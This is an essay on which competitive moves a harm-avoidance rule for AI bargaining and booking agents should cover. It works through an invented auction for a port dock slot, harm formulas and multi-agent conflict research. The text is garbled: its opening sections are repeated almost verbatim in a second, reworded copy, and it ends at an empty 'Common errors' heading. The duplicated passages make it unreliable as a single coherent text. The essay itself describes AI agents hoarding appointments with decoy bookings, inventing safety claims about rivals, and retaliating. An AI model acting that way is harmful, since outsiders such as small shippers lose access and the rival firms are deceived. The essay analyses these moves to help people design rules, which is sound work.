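# Which escalations should an AI agent's harm-avoidance rules cover? Moves that hurt outsiders and moves that shift surplus between rivals

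## Agents, rivals and outsiders: the problem and its terms

AI agents have begun to bid, book and haggle on behalf of people and firms. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as an autonomous system that perceives its environment and acts on it to reach a goal. Most of the agents discussed here run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. A harm-avoidance rule is an instruction or trained disposition that stops an agent from harming others, even when the harm would serve whoever the agent works for. Such a rule is hard to write for an agent that competes, because the agent's ordinary job is to get things that somebody else also wants.

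### One dock slot

Take two invented trucking firms, Alder and Birch. Each has a container to deliver to the same port terminal before a ship sails, and each has handed its bookings to an AI agent. The terminal admits trucks by appointment. Terminals see appointments as a way to spread truck traffic evenly over the day, as Mongelluzzo (2026) reported in the *Journal of Commerce*, a shipping trade magazine. The simplest systems, according to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Types of Container Terminal Truck Appointment Systems*, offer a fixed number of slots on an online platform. One morning slot is left, and the terminal will sell it to the higher bidder. (The auction is an assumption of the example. On the simplest platforms firms just book.)

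Alder's agent could outbid Birch or turn down Birch's proposal that the two trucks share the window. It could also book every other slot that day, with no trucks to fill them, so that Birch has no alternative, or tell the terminal and Birch's customers that Birch's trucks are unsafe. All of these are escalations, meaning moves that raise the stakes or the pressure on a rival, but they differ in who bears the loss.

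If Alder outbids Birch, Alder pays the higher price to the terminal, and Birch goes without a slot it wanted. Birch's customer may get its container to the ship late, but the customer's contract with Birch settles who bears a delay. If Alder refuses to share a slot, Birch is no worse off than before and still has to find another. If both trucks would have fitted into the window, the two firms also lose a gain they could have split, but only they bear that loss.

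Booking slots with no truck to fill them has much wider effects, and it has a real-world counterpart. Air Freight News' *Port of Oakland harbor truckers speak out* reports that the head of one trucking firm said at a briefing at the port in August 2025 that he had "heard" of bad actors who use AI or some other automation to take up to 70 appointments a day and then don't show up. That claim is hearsay, but the no-shows themselves are better attested. In Air Freight News' *CargoSprint's Krissman on harbor truck appointment upgrades* (2025), the chief executive of CargoSprint, which supplies the port's booking system, described carriers that book and then cancel late or never arrive, though he did not blame AI for it. Many no-shows are innocent. APM Terminals' *Pier 400 Los Angeles Truck Appointment System Updates* (2021), a notice to truckers from a terminal operator, lists traffic, paperwork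 and delays at other terminals among the causes.

Whatever the motive, somebody else ends up without a slot, and that may be a fruit exporter in the San Joaquin Valley who has no quarrel with Alder or Birch. Another executive at the Oakland briefing said exporters cannot book a load of fruit onto a ship without a terminal appointment, and Air Freight News reported that some were moving their cargo to Long Beach instead.

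Whether the story about Birch is true determines whom the attack on its reputation hurts, and how much. If Birch's brakes are bad, the warning loses Birch some business and may spare its customers an accident. If Alder's agent made the story up, it hurts Birch and every customer who switches to a slower or more expensive haulier because of it.

### Where agents already bid and bargain

Alder and Birch are invented, but firms already use agents for most of what the example needs. DHL's contract-logistics division has AI agents that schedule appointments and coordinate urgent warehouse work by phone and email, as DHL (2025) announced. An agent from the supply-chain software company Project44, on sale since March 2026, launches small tenders among carriers and can negotiate contract renewals within limits that the customer sets, according to FreightWaves' *Project44 launches AI agent to automate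 freight procurement*. (The company's claim of a 4.1 percent cut in freight spending is its own figure, from early deployments.)

The fullest public record of agents bargaining for real people is *Project Deal* (2026), an office experiment by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Earlier work such as *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had one model play the buyer and another the seller in simulated haggling over consumer products, but in *Project Deal* the goods changed hands. Anthropic interviewed 69 of its employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, gave each an agent with a $100 budget, and let the agents trade for a week. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. No agent went back to its human for approval, even during a bidding war, and Anthropic says in a footnote that it does not think agents should work this way in the real world. It also says it did not make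 the market especially competitive or adversarial, so the experiment is weak evidence about how agents behave when a rival is pushing hard.

### The terms

The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Alder is the principal of its agent. A *rival* is a party that competes or bargains against the principal, directly or through its own agent. Birch is Alder's rival. An *outsider*, or third party, is anyone who is not competing, selling or bargaining in the dispute and has not agreed to bear the harm it causes, such as the fruit exporter. The terminal is not an outsider, because it sells the slot. A third trucking firm that wanted one of the hoarded slots is a less obvious case. It competes with Alder for business all year, but it counts as an outsider here because it had no part in the contest over this slot.

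An agent can fail its own principal. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which agents buy and sell for human users, attributes the users' losses to the agents' mistakes, since nothing in the set-up gives the agents interests of their own. A harm-avoidance rule addresses a different problem, in which an agent serves its principal well but hurts other people in doing so.

The remaining terms concern what the parties fight over, and the sale of a broken folding bike in the Anthropic experiment illustrates several of them. Anthropic ran four parallel versions of its market with different mixes of models. The same buyer paid the same seller $38 for the bike when the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 represented the seller, and $65 when the larger Claude Opus 4.5 did.

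A *reservation price* is the worst price, or more generally the worst terms, that a party would accept. Suppose the seller would have kept the bike rather than take less than $30, and the buyer would have paid up to $80. These two figures are made up, but the sale prices are real. The *surplus* is the total gain available from the deal, here $50. At $38 the seller gets $8 of it and the buyer gets $42, while at $65 the seller gets $35 and the buyer gets $15. A *transfer* changes how the surplus is divided but not its total, and the better model transferred $27 from the buyer to the seller.

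People who lose out in such transfers may never notice. Across the 161 items that sold at least twice, Anthropic estimates that sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more for the same item and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet participants rated the deals that Haiku made for them as fair as those that Opus made. Some participants had told their agents to bargain hard, but the instruction had no statistically significant effect on what they got once Anthropic allowed for the higher prices they had asked for in the first place. A rule about an agent's tone would therefore miss most of the money that shifted between participants in that market. Whether a rule should cover those shifts is a separate question, since nobody was cheated of anything they owned.

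*Waste* is value that one party loses and nobody gains. APM Terminals orders dockworkers for each shift based on the number of confirmed truck appointments. When a booked truck doesn't come, the crew may still get its wages, but the hour of work the terminal paid for moves no container and benefits nobody.

A *fallback option* is what a party will do if there is no deal. At the Oakland briefing, the head of the trucking firm Best Drayage said that daytime export appointments were often gone for up to a week ahead, "except maybe at 1:00 AM". That night slot is Birch's fallback option, and it sets Birch's reservation price for the morning slot. The less Birch minds driving at night, the less it will pay for the morning. Hoarding gives an agent leverage by making a rival's fallback worse. If Alder's agent takes the night slot as well, Birch's reservation price for the morning slot goes up, and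 Birch will accept terms it would have refused the day before.

All this assumes that a party considers its fallback option before it agrees. People mostly do, but language-model agents do so less reliably. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) reports that, in simulated markets, some seller agents instructed to care about overall efficiency traded at a loss when they could have stayed out and earned zero. Some buyer agents kept returning to sellers although they would have earned more by staying away. Such an agent can lose a contest it should have left, and pressure on its fallback option may not change its behavior as the theory predicts.

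### Two simple rules

The natural first draft of a harm-avoidance rule, "harm nobody", cannot be satisfied when two trucks compete for one slot. If Alder's agent wins the auction, Birch is worse off, and if it loses, Alder is worse off. Reading "nobody" as "nobody except the principal" would let the agent act, but only by dropping out of every contest it enters, so no firm would use it.

The trouble is not confined to auctions. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people play bargaining games in groups of three, in which the players swapped coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each of them. Every completed swap changed what two of the players held, and so widened or narrowed the set of swaps open to the third. An agent that must never narrow anyone's options could not trade in that game at all. Staying out would have had a price as well. When players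 could hand their turns to an AI delegate, the group's total surplus rose, and players who had no help from the AI gained 21.6 percent more surplus, because the delegates put better offers on the table for everyone. (The game is a stylised one, and Zhu and colleagues leave open whether the result holds elsewhere.)

A defender of the rule can answer that Birch accepted the risk of losing when it placed a bid, so losing is not a harm in the relevant sense. I think most people would agree, but this answer depends on consent, so the rule has to state that and specify what the consent covers. Birch agreed to the risk of being outbid, but not to having lies told about its brakes.

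## Agents, rivals and outsiders: the problem and its terms

AI agents have begun to bid, book and haggle on behalf of people and firms. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as an autonomous system that perceives its environment and acts on it to reach a goal. Most of the agents discussed here run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. A harm-avoidance rule is an instruction or trained disposition that stops an agent from harming others, even when the harm would benefit whoever the agent works for. Such a rule is hard to write for an agent that competes, because the agent's ordinary job is to get things that someone else also wants.

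### One dock slot

Take two invented trucking firms, Alder and Birch. Each has a container to deliver to the same port terminal before a ship sails, and each has handed its bookings to an AI agent. The terminal admits trucks by appointment. Terminals see appointments as a way to spread truck traffic evenly over the day, as Mongelluzzo (2026) reported in the *Journal of Commerce*, a shipping trade magazine. The simplest systems, according to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Types of Container Terminal Truck Appointment Systems*, offer a fixed number of slots on an online platform. One morning slot is left, and the terminal will sell it to the higher bidder. (The auction is an assumption of the example. On the simplest platforms firms just book.)

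Alder's agent could outbid Birch or turn down Birch's proposal that the two trucks share the window. It could also book every other slot that day, with no truck to send, so that Birch has nowhere else to go. Or it could tell the terminal and Birch's customers that Birch's trucks are unsafe. All of these are *escalations*, meaning moves that raise the stakes or the pressure on a rival, but the losses fall on different parties.

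If Alder outbids Birch, Alder pays the terminal the higher price and Birch goes without a slot it had hoped for. (Birch's customer may get its container to the ship late, but its contract with Birch covers who bears a delay.) If Alder refuses to share its slot, Birch is no worse off than before and still has to look for another. If both trucks would have fitted into the window, the firms also miss a gain they could have split, but that loss falls only on them.

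Booking slots with no truck to fill them has much wider effects, and it has a real counterpart. Air Freight News' *Port of Oakland harbor truckers speak out* covers an August 2025 briefing at which Marcus Vierra, head of the trucking firm Best Drayage, said he had "heard" of bad actors who use AI or some other automation to take up to 70 appointments a day and then don't show up. That claim is hearsay, but the no-shows themselves are better attested. In Air Freight News' *CargoSprint’s Krissman on harbor truck appointment upgrades* (2025), Caro Krissman, chief executive of CargoSprint, which supplies the port's booking system, described carriers that book and then cancel late or never arrive, though he did not blame AI. Many no-shows are innocent. APM Terminals' *Pier 400 Los Angeles Truck Appointment System Updates* (2021), a notice from a terminal operator to its truckers, lists traffic,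 paperwork and delays at other terminals among the causes.

Whatever the motive, someone else goes without a slot, and that may be a fruit exporter in the San Joaquin Valley who has no dispute with Alder or Birch. Another executive at the Oakland briefing said that exporters cannot book a load of fruit onto a ship without a terminal appointment, and Air Freight News reported that some were moving their cargo to Long Beach instead.

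The harm from the attack on Birch's reputation, and who suffers it, depends on whether the story is true. If Birch's brakes are bad, the warning loses Birch some business and may spare its customers an accident. If Alder's agent made the story up, it harms Birch and every customer who switches to a slower or more expensive haulier because of it.

### Where agents already bid and bargain

Firms already use agents for most of what the example needs. DHL's contract-logistics division has AI agents that schedule appointments and coordinate urgent warehouse work by phone and email, as DHL (2025) announced. An agent from the supply-chain software company Project44, available from March 2026, launches small tenders among carriers and can negotiate contract renewals within limits that the customer sets, according to FreightWaves' *Project44 launches AI agent to automate freight procurement*. (The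 4.1 percent cut in freight spending from early deployments is the company's own figure.)

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gives a detailed record of agents bargaining for real people in an office experiment. Earlier work such as *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had one model play the buyer and another the seller in simulated haggling over consumer products, but in *Project Deal* the goods changed hands. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had Claude interview 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, gave each an agent with a $100 budget, and let the agents trade. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. No agent went back to its human for approval, even during a bidding war, and Anthropic adds in a footnote that it does not think agents should work this way in the real world. Anthropic also says it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial,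 so the experiment is good evidence that agents can strike bargains for people but weak evidence about how they behave when a rival pushes hard.

### The terms

The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, in this case Alder. A *rival* is a party that competes or bargains against the principal, directly or through its own agent. Here the rival is Birch, whether a human dispatcher or software places its bids. An *outsider*, or third party, is anyone who is neither competing, selling nor bargaining in the dispute and has not agreed to bear its costs. The fruit exporter is an outsider, but the terminal is not, because it sells the slot. A third trucking firm that wanted one of the hoarded slots is a less obvious case. It competes with Alder for business all year, but it had no part in the dispute over this slot, so here it counts as an outsider.

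An agent can fail its own principal. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which agents act for human users, traces the users' losses to the agents' mistakes rather than to a conflict of interest between agent and user. A harm-avoidance rule instead addresses the agent that serves its principal well and hurts other people in doing so.

The remaining terms describe what the parties compete for, and the sale of a broken folding bike in the Anthropic experiment illustrates several of them. Anthropic ran its market four times in parallel with different mixes of models. The same buyer paid the same seller $38 for the bike when the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 represented the seller, and $65 when the larger Claude Opus 4.5 did.

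A *reservation price* is the worst price, or more generally the worst terms, that a party would accept. Suppose the seller would have accepted no less than $30 for the bike and the buyer would have paid up to $80. (Both figures are made up; only the sale prices are real.) The *surplus* is the total gain available from the deal, here $80 minus $30, or $50. At $38 the seller gets $8 of it and the buyer $42, while at $65 the seller gets $35 and the buyer $15. A *transfer* changes who gets the surplus but not its total, and the better model transferred $27 from buyer to seller.

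People who get the worse side of such transfers may never notice. Across the 161 items that sold at least twice, Anthropic estimates that an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet participants rated Haiku's deals just as fair as Opus's. Aggressive bargaining did not explain the difference. Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, but this had no statistically significant effect on what they got once Anthropic controlled for their higher initial asking prices. A rule about an agent's tone would therefore miss most of the money that shifted in that market. Whether a rule should cover those shifts is a separate question, because the losing side still got a deal within its limits.

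*Waste* is value that one party loses and nobody gains. APM Terminals orders dockworkers for each shift based on the number of confirmed truck appointments. When a truck doesn't come, the crew may still receive their wages, but the hour of work the terminal paid for moves no container and is of no use to anyone.

A *fallback option* is what a party will do if there is no deal. Vierra told the Oakland briefing that daytime appointments for exports were gone for up to a week ahead, and that the only thing left was "maybe at 1:00 AM". That night slot is Birch's fallback option, and it determines Birch's reservation price for a morning slot. The less Birch minds driving at night, the less it will pay for the morning. Hoarding gives a rival leverage by making the fallback worse. If Alder's agent also takes the night slot, Birch's reservation price for the morning slot rises, and Birch will accept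 terms it would have refused the day before.

All this assumes that a party considers its fallback option before agreeing, and language-model agents often don't. In the simulated markets of *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), seller agents told to care about overall efficiency frequently traded at a loss when they could have stayed out and earned zero. Some buyer agents kept returning to sellers although they would have earned more by staying away. Only about 50 to 60 percent of human sellers took part in the same market, while participation among the agents was often close to complete. Such an agent can stay in a contest it should have left, and pressure on its fallback option may not affect it as the theory predicts.

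### Two simple rules

No result of the auction satisfies "harm nobody", the natural first draft of a harm-avoidance rule. There is one slot for two trucks, and whichever firm loses the auction is worse off. If "nobody" excludes the agent's own principal, Alder's agent can comply, but only by dropping out of every contest it enters, and no firm would use an agent that did that.

Ordinary trade runs into the same trouble. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people play bargaining games in groups of three, in which the players swapped coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each of them. Every completed swap changed what two of the players held, and so widened or narrowed the set of swaps open to the third. An agent that must never narrow anyone's options could hardly trade in that game at all. Staying out would have had a price as well. When players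 could hand their turns to an AI delegate, the group's total surplus rose, and counterparts who played without the AI's help gained 21.6 percent more, because the delegates put better offers on the table. (The game is a stylised one, and Zhu and colleagues leave open whether the result holds elsewhere.)

A defender of the rule can answer that Birch accepted the risk of losing when it placed a bid, so losing is not a harm in the relevant sense. That seems right, but the answer depends on Birch's consent, so the rule must make consent an explicit condition and define its limits. Birch agreed to the chance that Alder would pay more, but not to lies about its brakes.

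The opposite draft, "do whatever the principal may lawfully want", has some merit. Alder is responsible for what its agent does, and the law in many countries already forbids a firm to spread damaging falsehoods about a competitor, so the rule forbids the invented story about the brakes. But it could easily allow the hoarding. When APM Terminals wrote to its truckers in 2021, missing an appointment at its Los Angeles terminal had no consequences. The operator announced charges of $25 for a late cancellation and $65 for a missed appointment, after a New Jersey pilot in which truckers' performance improved by 22 percent.

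Charges like these help, but an agent under this rule will treat them as a price. Missing a block of 70 appointments, the figure in the Oakland rumour, would cost $4,550 a day at the Los Angeles rate. If keeping Birch off the dock is worth more than that to Alder, the agent will pay the terminal, and the fruit exporter will get none of the money.

Ports still function with human dispatchers working under something like this rule, but dispatchers are also limited by their own time. Krissman described truckers going to each terminal in turn and pressing the refresh button until an appointment came up. A person who has to do that will probably not collect seventy spare slots to annoy a competitor, whereas software can keep refreshing all day. The law has not caught up either. Anthropic writes that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist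 yet". That is a little strong, since contract and fraud law still bind the people behind the agent, but the law is too unfinished for a rule to rely on it entirely.

### The order of work

A better rule has to depend on who bears a loss and how the loss came about. The first step is to establish who gains from a move, who loses, how much, and compared with what. The second is to identify the kind of move, because a threat, a higher bid and an act of retaliation (a coding agent supplied a real case in February 2026) each need their own test. Restraint needs one too, since two agents that stop competing can leave outsiders worse off than two that fight. It makes sense to decide which moves the rule covers, and to compare the answer with the rules that AI developers have published, only after these two steps. The last step is to put the agent into disputes like Alder's and watch what it does,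 including whether it still bids to win when no outsider stands to lose.

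## Working out who gains and who loses from a move

Whether a rule should stop one of Alder's moves depends partly on arithmetic. The calculation has five steps.

1. List everyone whose position the move changes, including the principal, the rival, the seller and any outsiders.
2. Fix the *baseline*, the situation to compare the move with. Usually this is what would have happened if the agent had not made the move.
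3. For each party, write down what it gets after the move minus what it gets in the baseline.
4. Add up the changes. Payments from one party to another cancel, so the sum is the value that the move creates or destroys.
5. Read the outsiders' line separately, whatever the sum.

### Three moves for one slot

Suppose the last morning slot is worth $100 to Alder and $80 to Birch, and Birch has the leading bid, at $60. In the baseline, where Alder's agent does nothing more, Birch pays the terminal $60 and comes out $20 ahead, and Alder gets nothing.

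Alder's agent could bid $81 and win. Alder then gains $19, Birch loses the $20 it would have made, and the terminal collects $21 more than it would have from Birch. The sum is +$20, the difference between what the slot is worth to Alder and to Birch. The price has no effect on that sum. If Alder had paid $90, it would have gained $10 and the terminal would have collected $30 more, and the total would still be +$20.

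Alternatively, the agent could push the bidding up until Birch has to pay $79, and then stop. Birch still gets the slot but makes $1 on it instead of $20, and the terminal gets the other $19. This is a pure transfer, so the gains and losses sum to zero. Alder gains nothing directly, so it would need another reason to do this, such as leaving Birch with less money for the next auction.

The third move leaves the bid at $60 and takes away something else that Birch needs. Say Birch's truck must come back in the afternoon to return the empty container, and the morning slot is no use to Birch unless it can book that second visit. Afternoon slots are free to book, and the terminal charges $1 for each no-show. Alder's agent books the last ten with no trucks to send, Birch gives up, and Alder gets the morning slot for $60. Ten small shippers who wanted those afternoon slots miss the ship and lose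 $15 each. (Unlike the slots that Alder hoarded earlier, these are not Birch's fallback. Birch needs one of them as well as the morning slot, so losing them drives it out.)

| Move | Alder | Birch | Terminal | Ten shippers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder wins at $81 | +19 | −20 | +21 | 0 | +20 |
| Alder bids Birch up to $79 and stops | 0 | −19 | +19 | 0 | 0 |
| Alder makes ten decoy bookings and wins at $60 | +30 | −20 | +10 | −150 | −130 |

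Birch loses almost the same amount in every row, so a rule based only on the rival's loss could not distinguish an honest bid from the decoys. A bigger worry is that an agent that cares only about its principal's payoff will choose the decoys, because they earn Alder $30 and the honest bid earns only $19.

The total alone can also mislead. If each shipper lost only $1, the decoys would have a total of +10, and an agent that went by the total would use them at the expense of ten people who had nothing to do with the auction. But the shippers' line is not enough by itself. If Alder had filled the ten afternoon slots with real trucks, each earning it $30, the shippers would have lost the same $150 and Alder would have made $300 from the slots. Only the total distinguishes using the slots for real trucks from hoarding them with decoys.

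### Price effects and real spillovers

Outsiders can also lose money without any loss of total value. Suppose the terminal sees Alder pay $81, concludes that morning slots are too cheap, and charges twenty other truckers $3 more each the following week. Those truckers, who had no part in the auction, together lose $60 to the terminal.

Economists call this a *pecuniary externality*, or price effect, which is a gain or loss that reaches someone only through a changed market price. A *real spillover* reaches an outsider directly, as damage, delay or lost access. Jacob Viner drew the distinction in the early 1930s, and Scitovsky's *Two Concepts of External Economies* (1954) developed it by separating the effects firms have on one another through the market from those they have directly. The shippers' $150 loss is a real spillover because they lose access to the dock and nobody receives the $150.

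The usual view is that price effects don't justify interfering with a market. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that many so-called network externalities are not market failures, because they are only pecuniary, meaning that they act through prices. An agent therefore needs two entries on the outsiders' line, one for price effects and one for real spillovers. Any loss in the price entry should be matched by a gain elsewhere in the table. If it isn't, either the list of parties is incomplete or the price change has destroyed some value.

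A move can destroy value in several ways, and market power is the most familiar. Suppose it costs Alder $30 to haul a container, a shipper gains $50 from having it hauled, and competition keeps the price at $35. If Alder drives its competitors out and charges $55, this shipper stops shipping. The shipper loses its $15 gain and Alder loses its $5 profit on that container, so $20 of value is lost. Alder accepts its loss because the remaining customers pay it more, but those extra payments are a transfer rather than new value. The agent that wins one auction at $81 does not destroy value this way, but an agent that wins every slot for a month might.

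Missing markets have a similar effect. Suppose the auctioned slot is now worth only $75 to Alder and still $80 to Birch, but Birch's bank will lend it no more than $70. Alder wins with a bid of $71. It gains $4, the terminal gains $11 and Birch loses $20, for a total of −$5. Without any lying or blocking, the slot has gone to the firm that can make less of it, because Birch could not borrow against a profit it was sure to earn. Lee and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*, argued that price effects also matter when people cannot buy contracts, such as insurance, that pay out only if a particular event occurs. A jump in slot prices may hurt a trucker who cannot insure against it much more than the same money helps the terminal.

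Poor information can also reduce total surplus. If the terminal cannot tell decoys from real bookings, it may start charging everybody $5 to book. A shipper who values a slot at $4 then won't book, so the slot stays empty and that $4 of value is lost.

Greenwald and Stiglitz, in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (1986), separated out the price effects that cancel and found that, when information is imperfect, the remaining ones almost always leave room for a tax that would make some people better off and nobody worse off. Stiglitz (1991), in *The Invisible Hand and Modern Welfare Economics*, calls such markets inefficient in a "constrained" sense, meaning that even a government with no better information than the traders, and no power to create the missing markets, could improve on the outcome.

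The theorem concerns what a well-chosen tax could achieve across an economy, so it doesn't require an agent to consider every price effect, even though almost every real market has imperfect information. An agent deciding on one bid has no such tax to set and no way to work out which prices are wrong. It makes more sense for the agent to assume that price effects cancel unless it has specific evidence that they don't, for example, that its principal already holds most of the slots, that it is winning only because a rival has run out of credit, or that the seller has raised prices for everyone because of something the agent did.

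### Harm measured against a default

The table records gains and losses, and a harm-avoidance rule needs to know which of the losses are harms. Researchers have tried to give automated systems an exact definition. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account, by which an action harms a person if she would have been better off had the agent not performed it. To turn this into a number, they compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had taken some *default action*. When nothing is uncertain, the definition comes to

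harm = max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

where U stands for how well off the person is. When the agent cannot be sure what the default action would have led to, it averages over the possibilities:

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y<sub>ā</sub> = y\* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y))

Here a is the action the agent took, ā is the default action, x is the circumstances and y is the outcome. The sum runs over every outcome y\* that the default might have produced, each weighted by its probability given what actually happened.

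The formula counts gains as zero before it averages, and this order matters. Richens and colleagues explain why with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60 percent and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent. Both treatments leave 80 percent of patients alive. The first harms nobody, but the second harms 10 percent of patients, because half of those it kills would have lived without it. An average of outcomes doesn't show this harm, because the extra patients the second treatment saves offset the ones it harms.

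If the default in the auction is that Alder's agent makes no further bid, Birch would have been $20 ahead. Under the formula, Alder's winning bid therefore harms Birch by $20, exactly as much as the decoy bookings do. This is awkward because it means that anyone who wins an auction by outbidding the leading bidder does harm, so the formula has all the problems of the "harm nobody" rule.

Now suppose the default is that Alder's agent bids as any bidder would, up to what the slot is worth to Alder. Alder would then have won anyway and Birch would have had nothing, so the harm from the winning bid is zero. The shippers still lose $15 each to the decoys, since neither default includes any decoys. The second move gives a reason to doubt this default, which otherwise seems the better one for an auction. If Alder had bid up to its own value, Birch would have won nothing. Instead Birch has the slot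 at $79 and is $1 ahead, so by this measure Alder *benefits* Birch by running up the price.

Richens and colleagues accept that the default changes the answer, so they treat it as part of the question and let whoever is asking choose it. One of their examples is a woman who does not give a man a set of golf clubs. If she is a friend who merely thought about giving them to him, the default is that he gets no clubs, and she has not harmed him. But if she is a shop assistant and he has already paid for the clubs, the default is that he gets them, so she harms him by not handing them over.

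In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) define harm relative to a *default utility*, the level of well-being a person can reasonably expect. An act harms someone only if she ends up below that level and the act, rather than some alternative, caused an outcome that is worse for her. A diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where the default utility includes a tip because waiters count on one, but not in European countries where nobody expects one.

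In Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, the same idea becomes a formula:

harm = max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

where d is the default utility, u(o) is the value to the person of what happened, and u(o′) is the value of what an alternative act would have led to. If there are several alternatives, the largest result counts. When Alder wins, Birch ends up with 0 and would otherwise have had 20. If a leading bidder can expect to keep the slot, d is 20 and so is the harm. If a leading bid entitles Birch to nothing until the auction closes, d is 0 and there is no harm. The second answer is surely closer to how people understand auctions. As for the shippers, d is 15 if a customer of the terminal can expect to get a slot that no other truck is going to use, and it's hard to see why a customer shouldn't.

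Beckers and colleagues object that, when harm is measured against a default action, an agent that performs the default can never do harm. They imagine a doctor who prescribes the standard medicine to a patient with a rare allergy. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the doctor has performed it, so the formula gives zero harm although the patient is much worse off. Richens and colleagues answer that someone who asks whether the medicine hurt the patient wants a comparison with no medicine, so giving no medicine should be the default. The objection still matters for trading agents, whose developers may be tempted to make "what firms here normally do" the default. If firms at a port normally overbook, that default would make overbooking harmless by definition.

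Even with an agreed measure, adding up harm to different people is a problem. *Quantifying Harm* warns against just summing it, partly because a sum assumes that one person's loss of 1 matters exactly as much as another's. The paper also compares two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000, one harming only members of a poor minority and the other harming people at random. Most people would judge the two policies differently. Decoy bookings probably don't harm shippers at random, because a shipper with a large staff can book early or keep checking for cancellations, while a small one can't.

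A rule that relies on either formula therefore has to state its default for each kind of contest. For an auction, "the agent bids only for slots it means to use, up to what they are worth to its principal" works for the honest bid and for the decoys. It misses the bid that only runs up the price, which needs a test of its own. (Whether a harm is also a wrong is a further question, which the choice of moves for the rule to cover has to settle.)

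### Conflict that the parties would not want to avoid

A different test, used in some work on AI agents, is whether the parties to a dispute have wasted something they could have shared. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), conflict is costly if there is some other outcome that all the agents involved would have preferred. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how groups of AI systems can fail, similarly defines conflict as any outcome off the *Pareto frontier* when the agents' goals partly overlap. An outcome is off the frontier if somebody could gain without anybody else losing.

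These definitions depend on who counts as an agent involved. After the decoy bookings, Alder is $30 ahead, Birch has nothing, and the terminal has collected $70. Together they have $100, the most the morning slot can yield, so no other division of it would be better for all three. If only those three count, the decoys are not a costly conflict, even though ten shippers have lost $150.

When Alder runs the price up to $79 and stops, on the other hand, the three end up with $80 between them, because the slot stays with Birch. All of them would have preferred to see Alder take the slot for $95, with $85 going to the terminal and $10 to Birch for stepping aside. So the definition picks out the move that costs outsiders nothing and passes over the one that costs them most. An agent trained only to avoid costly conflict in this sense would have no reason to give up the decoys. (If the no-shows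 left dockworkers idle, the terminal would lose money too, and the decoys could count as costly after all. But that would be because of the terminal's loss, not the shippers'.)

Adding the shippers to the list solves the problem. Without the decoys they would be $150 better off, which is more than enough to pay Alder, Birch and the terminal to prefer that outcome. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* seems to use a wide list in one of its examples, in which an AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. The survey classes this as conflict, which makes sense only if the other diners are among the agents. It also has a separate category for collusion, in which parties cooperate at someone else's expense, as when firms agree to overcharge their customers. That covers part of the gap, but Alder can book ten slots without a partner.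 Center on Long-Term Risk begins with conflict that is bad by the AI systems' own standards and treats conflict that isn't as a separate problem. Its definition was meant to help agents stop wasting their own principals' gains, and it does that well enough, but it becomes misleading when a developer uses it as a definition of harm.

### The player who is not in the trade

Measuring a figure like the −150 in the shippers' column is much harder in a real market than in an invented example, where one can simply write it in. The three-player chip-trading experiment by Zhu and colleagues is a good illustration because every trade in it has exactly one outsider.

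A game lasts nine turns. On each turn, one player proposes a swap, say seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accept or decline. If both accept, the computer picks one of them at random to make the trade. A trade changes which swaps remain open to the player left out. Any loss or gain from that change is a real effect in the sense used here, because it changes what that player can get and not just the price. The trade also reveals something about what the chips are worth to the two who traded, since all three players see the trading history.

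However, both effects follow from the game's design, and Zhu and colleagues did not estimate either one trade by trade. Instead, they measured the overall surplus earned in each game by players who never used the AI for a proposal. Each group of three played three games in random order, one with an AI that advised, one with an AI that commented on the player's own plan, and one with an AI delegate that acted alone. Players could choose on each turn whether to use the AI. In games with the delegate, those who never used it for a proposal earned an average surplus of 0.218, as a share of the most the group could have made, compared with 0.179 for players in groups with no AI, which is the 21.6 percent gain mentioned earlier.

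The evidence for this gain is weaker than the figure suggests. The difference has a p-value of 0.054, which rises to 0.16 after correction for multiple comparisons, so it could well be due to chance. Players also chose whether to use the delegate, and those who declined may already have been better bargainers. Zhu and colleagues point out that the advisor games had almost as many accepted trades that began as AI proposals as the delegate games did (158 against 160), yet advisor-game players who never used the AI did no better than the baseline. They conclude that self-selection explains at least part of the gain. The groups with no AI came from an earlier experiment with the same recruitment and pay, so players were not randomly assigned to play without AI.

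Another of their results is better supported. When players in the delegate games made proposals by hand, the accepted ones created a joint surplus of 3.11 per trade, compared with 2.68 and 2.75 in the games with the other two kinds of AI. Joint surplus is what the two traders gain between them and excludes the third player, so this result doesn't show that the delegates improved trading for everybody.

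The experimenters could measure directly how each trade in the game affects the third player, because they know what every chip is worth to every player and already calculate the largest surplus a group could reach. They would calculate the most the third player could still gain before and after each trade, and compare the two. Anyone who tests an agent in a simulated market can do the same, and should expect some trades to help outsiders.

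### Common errors

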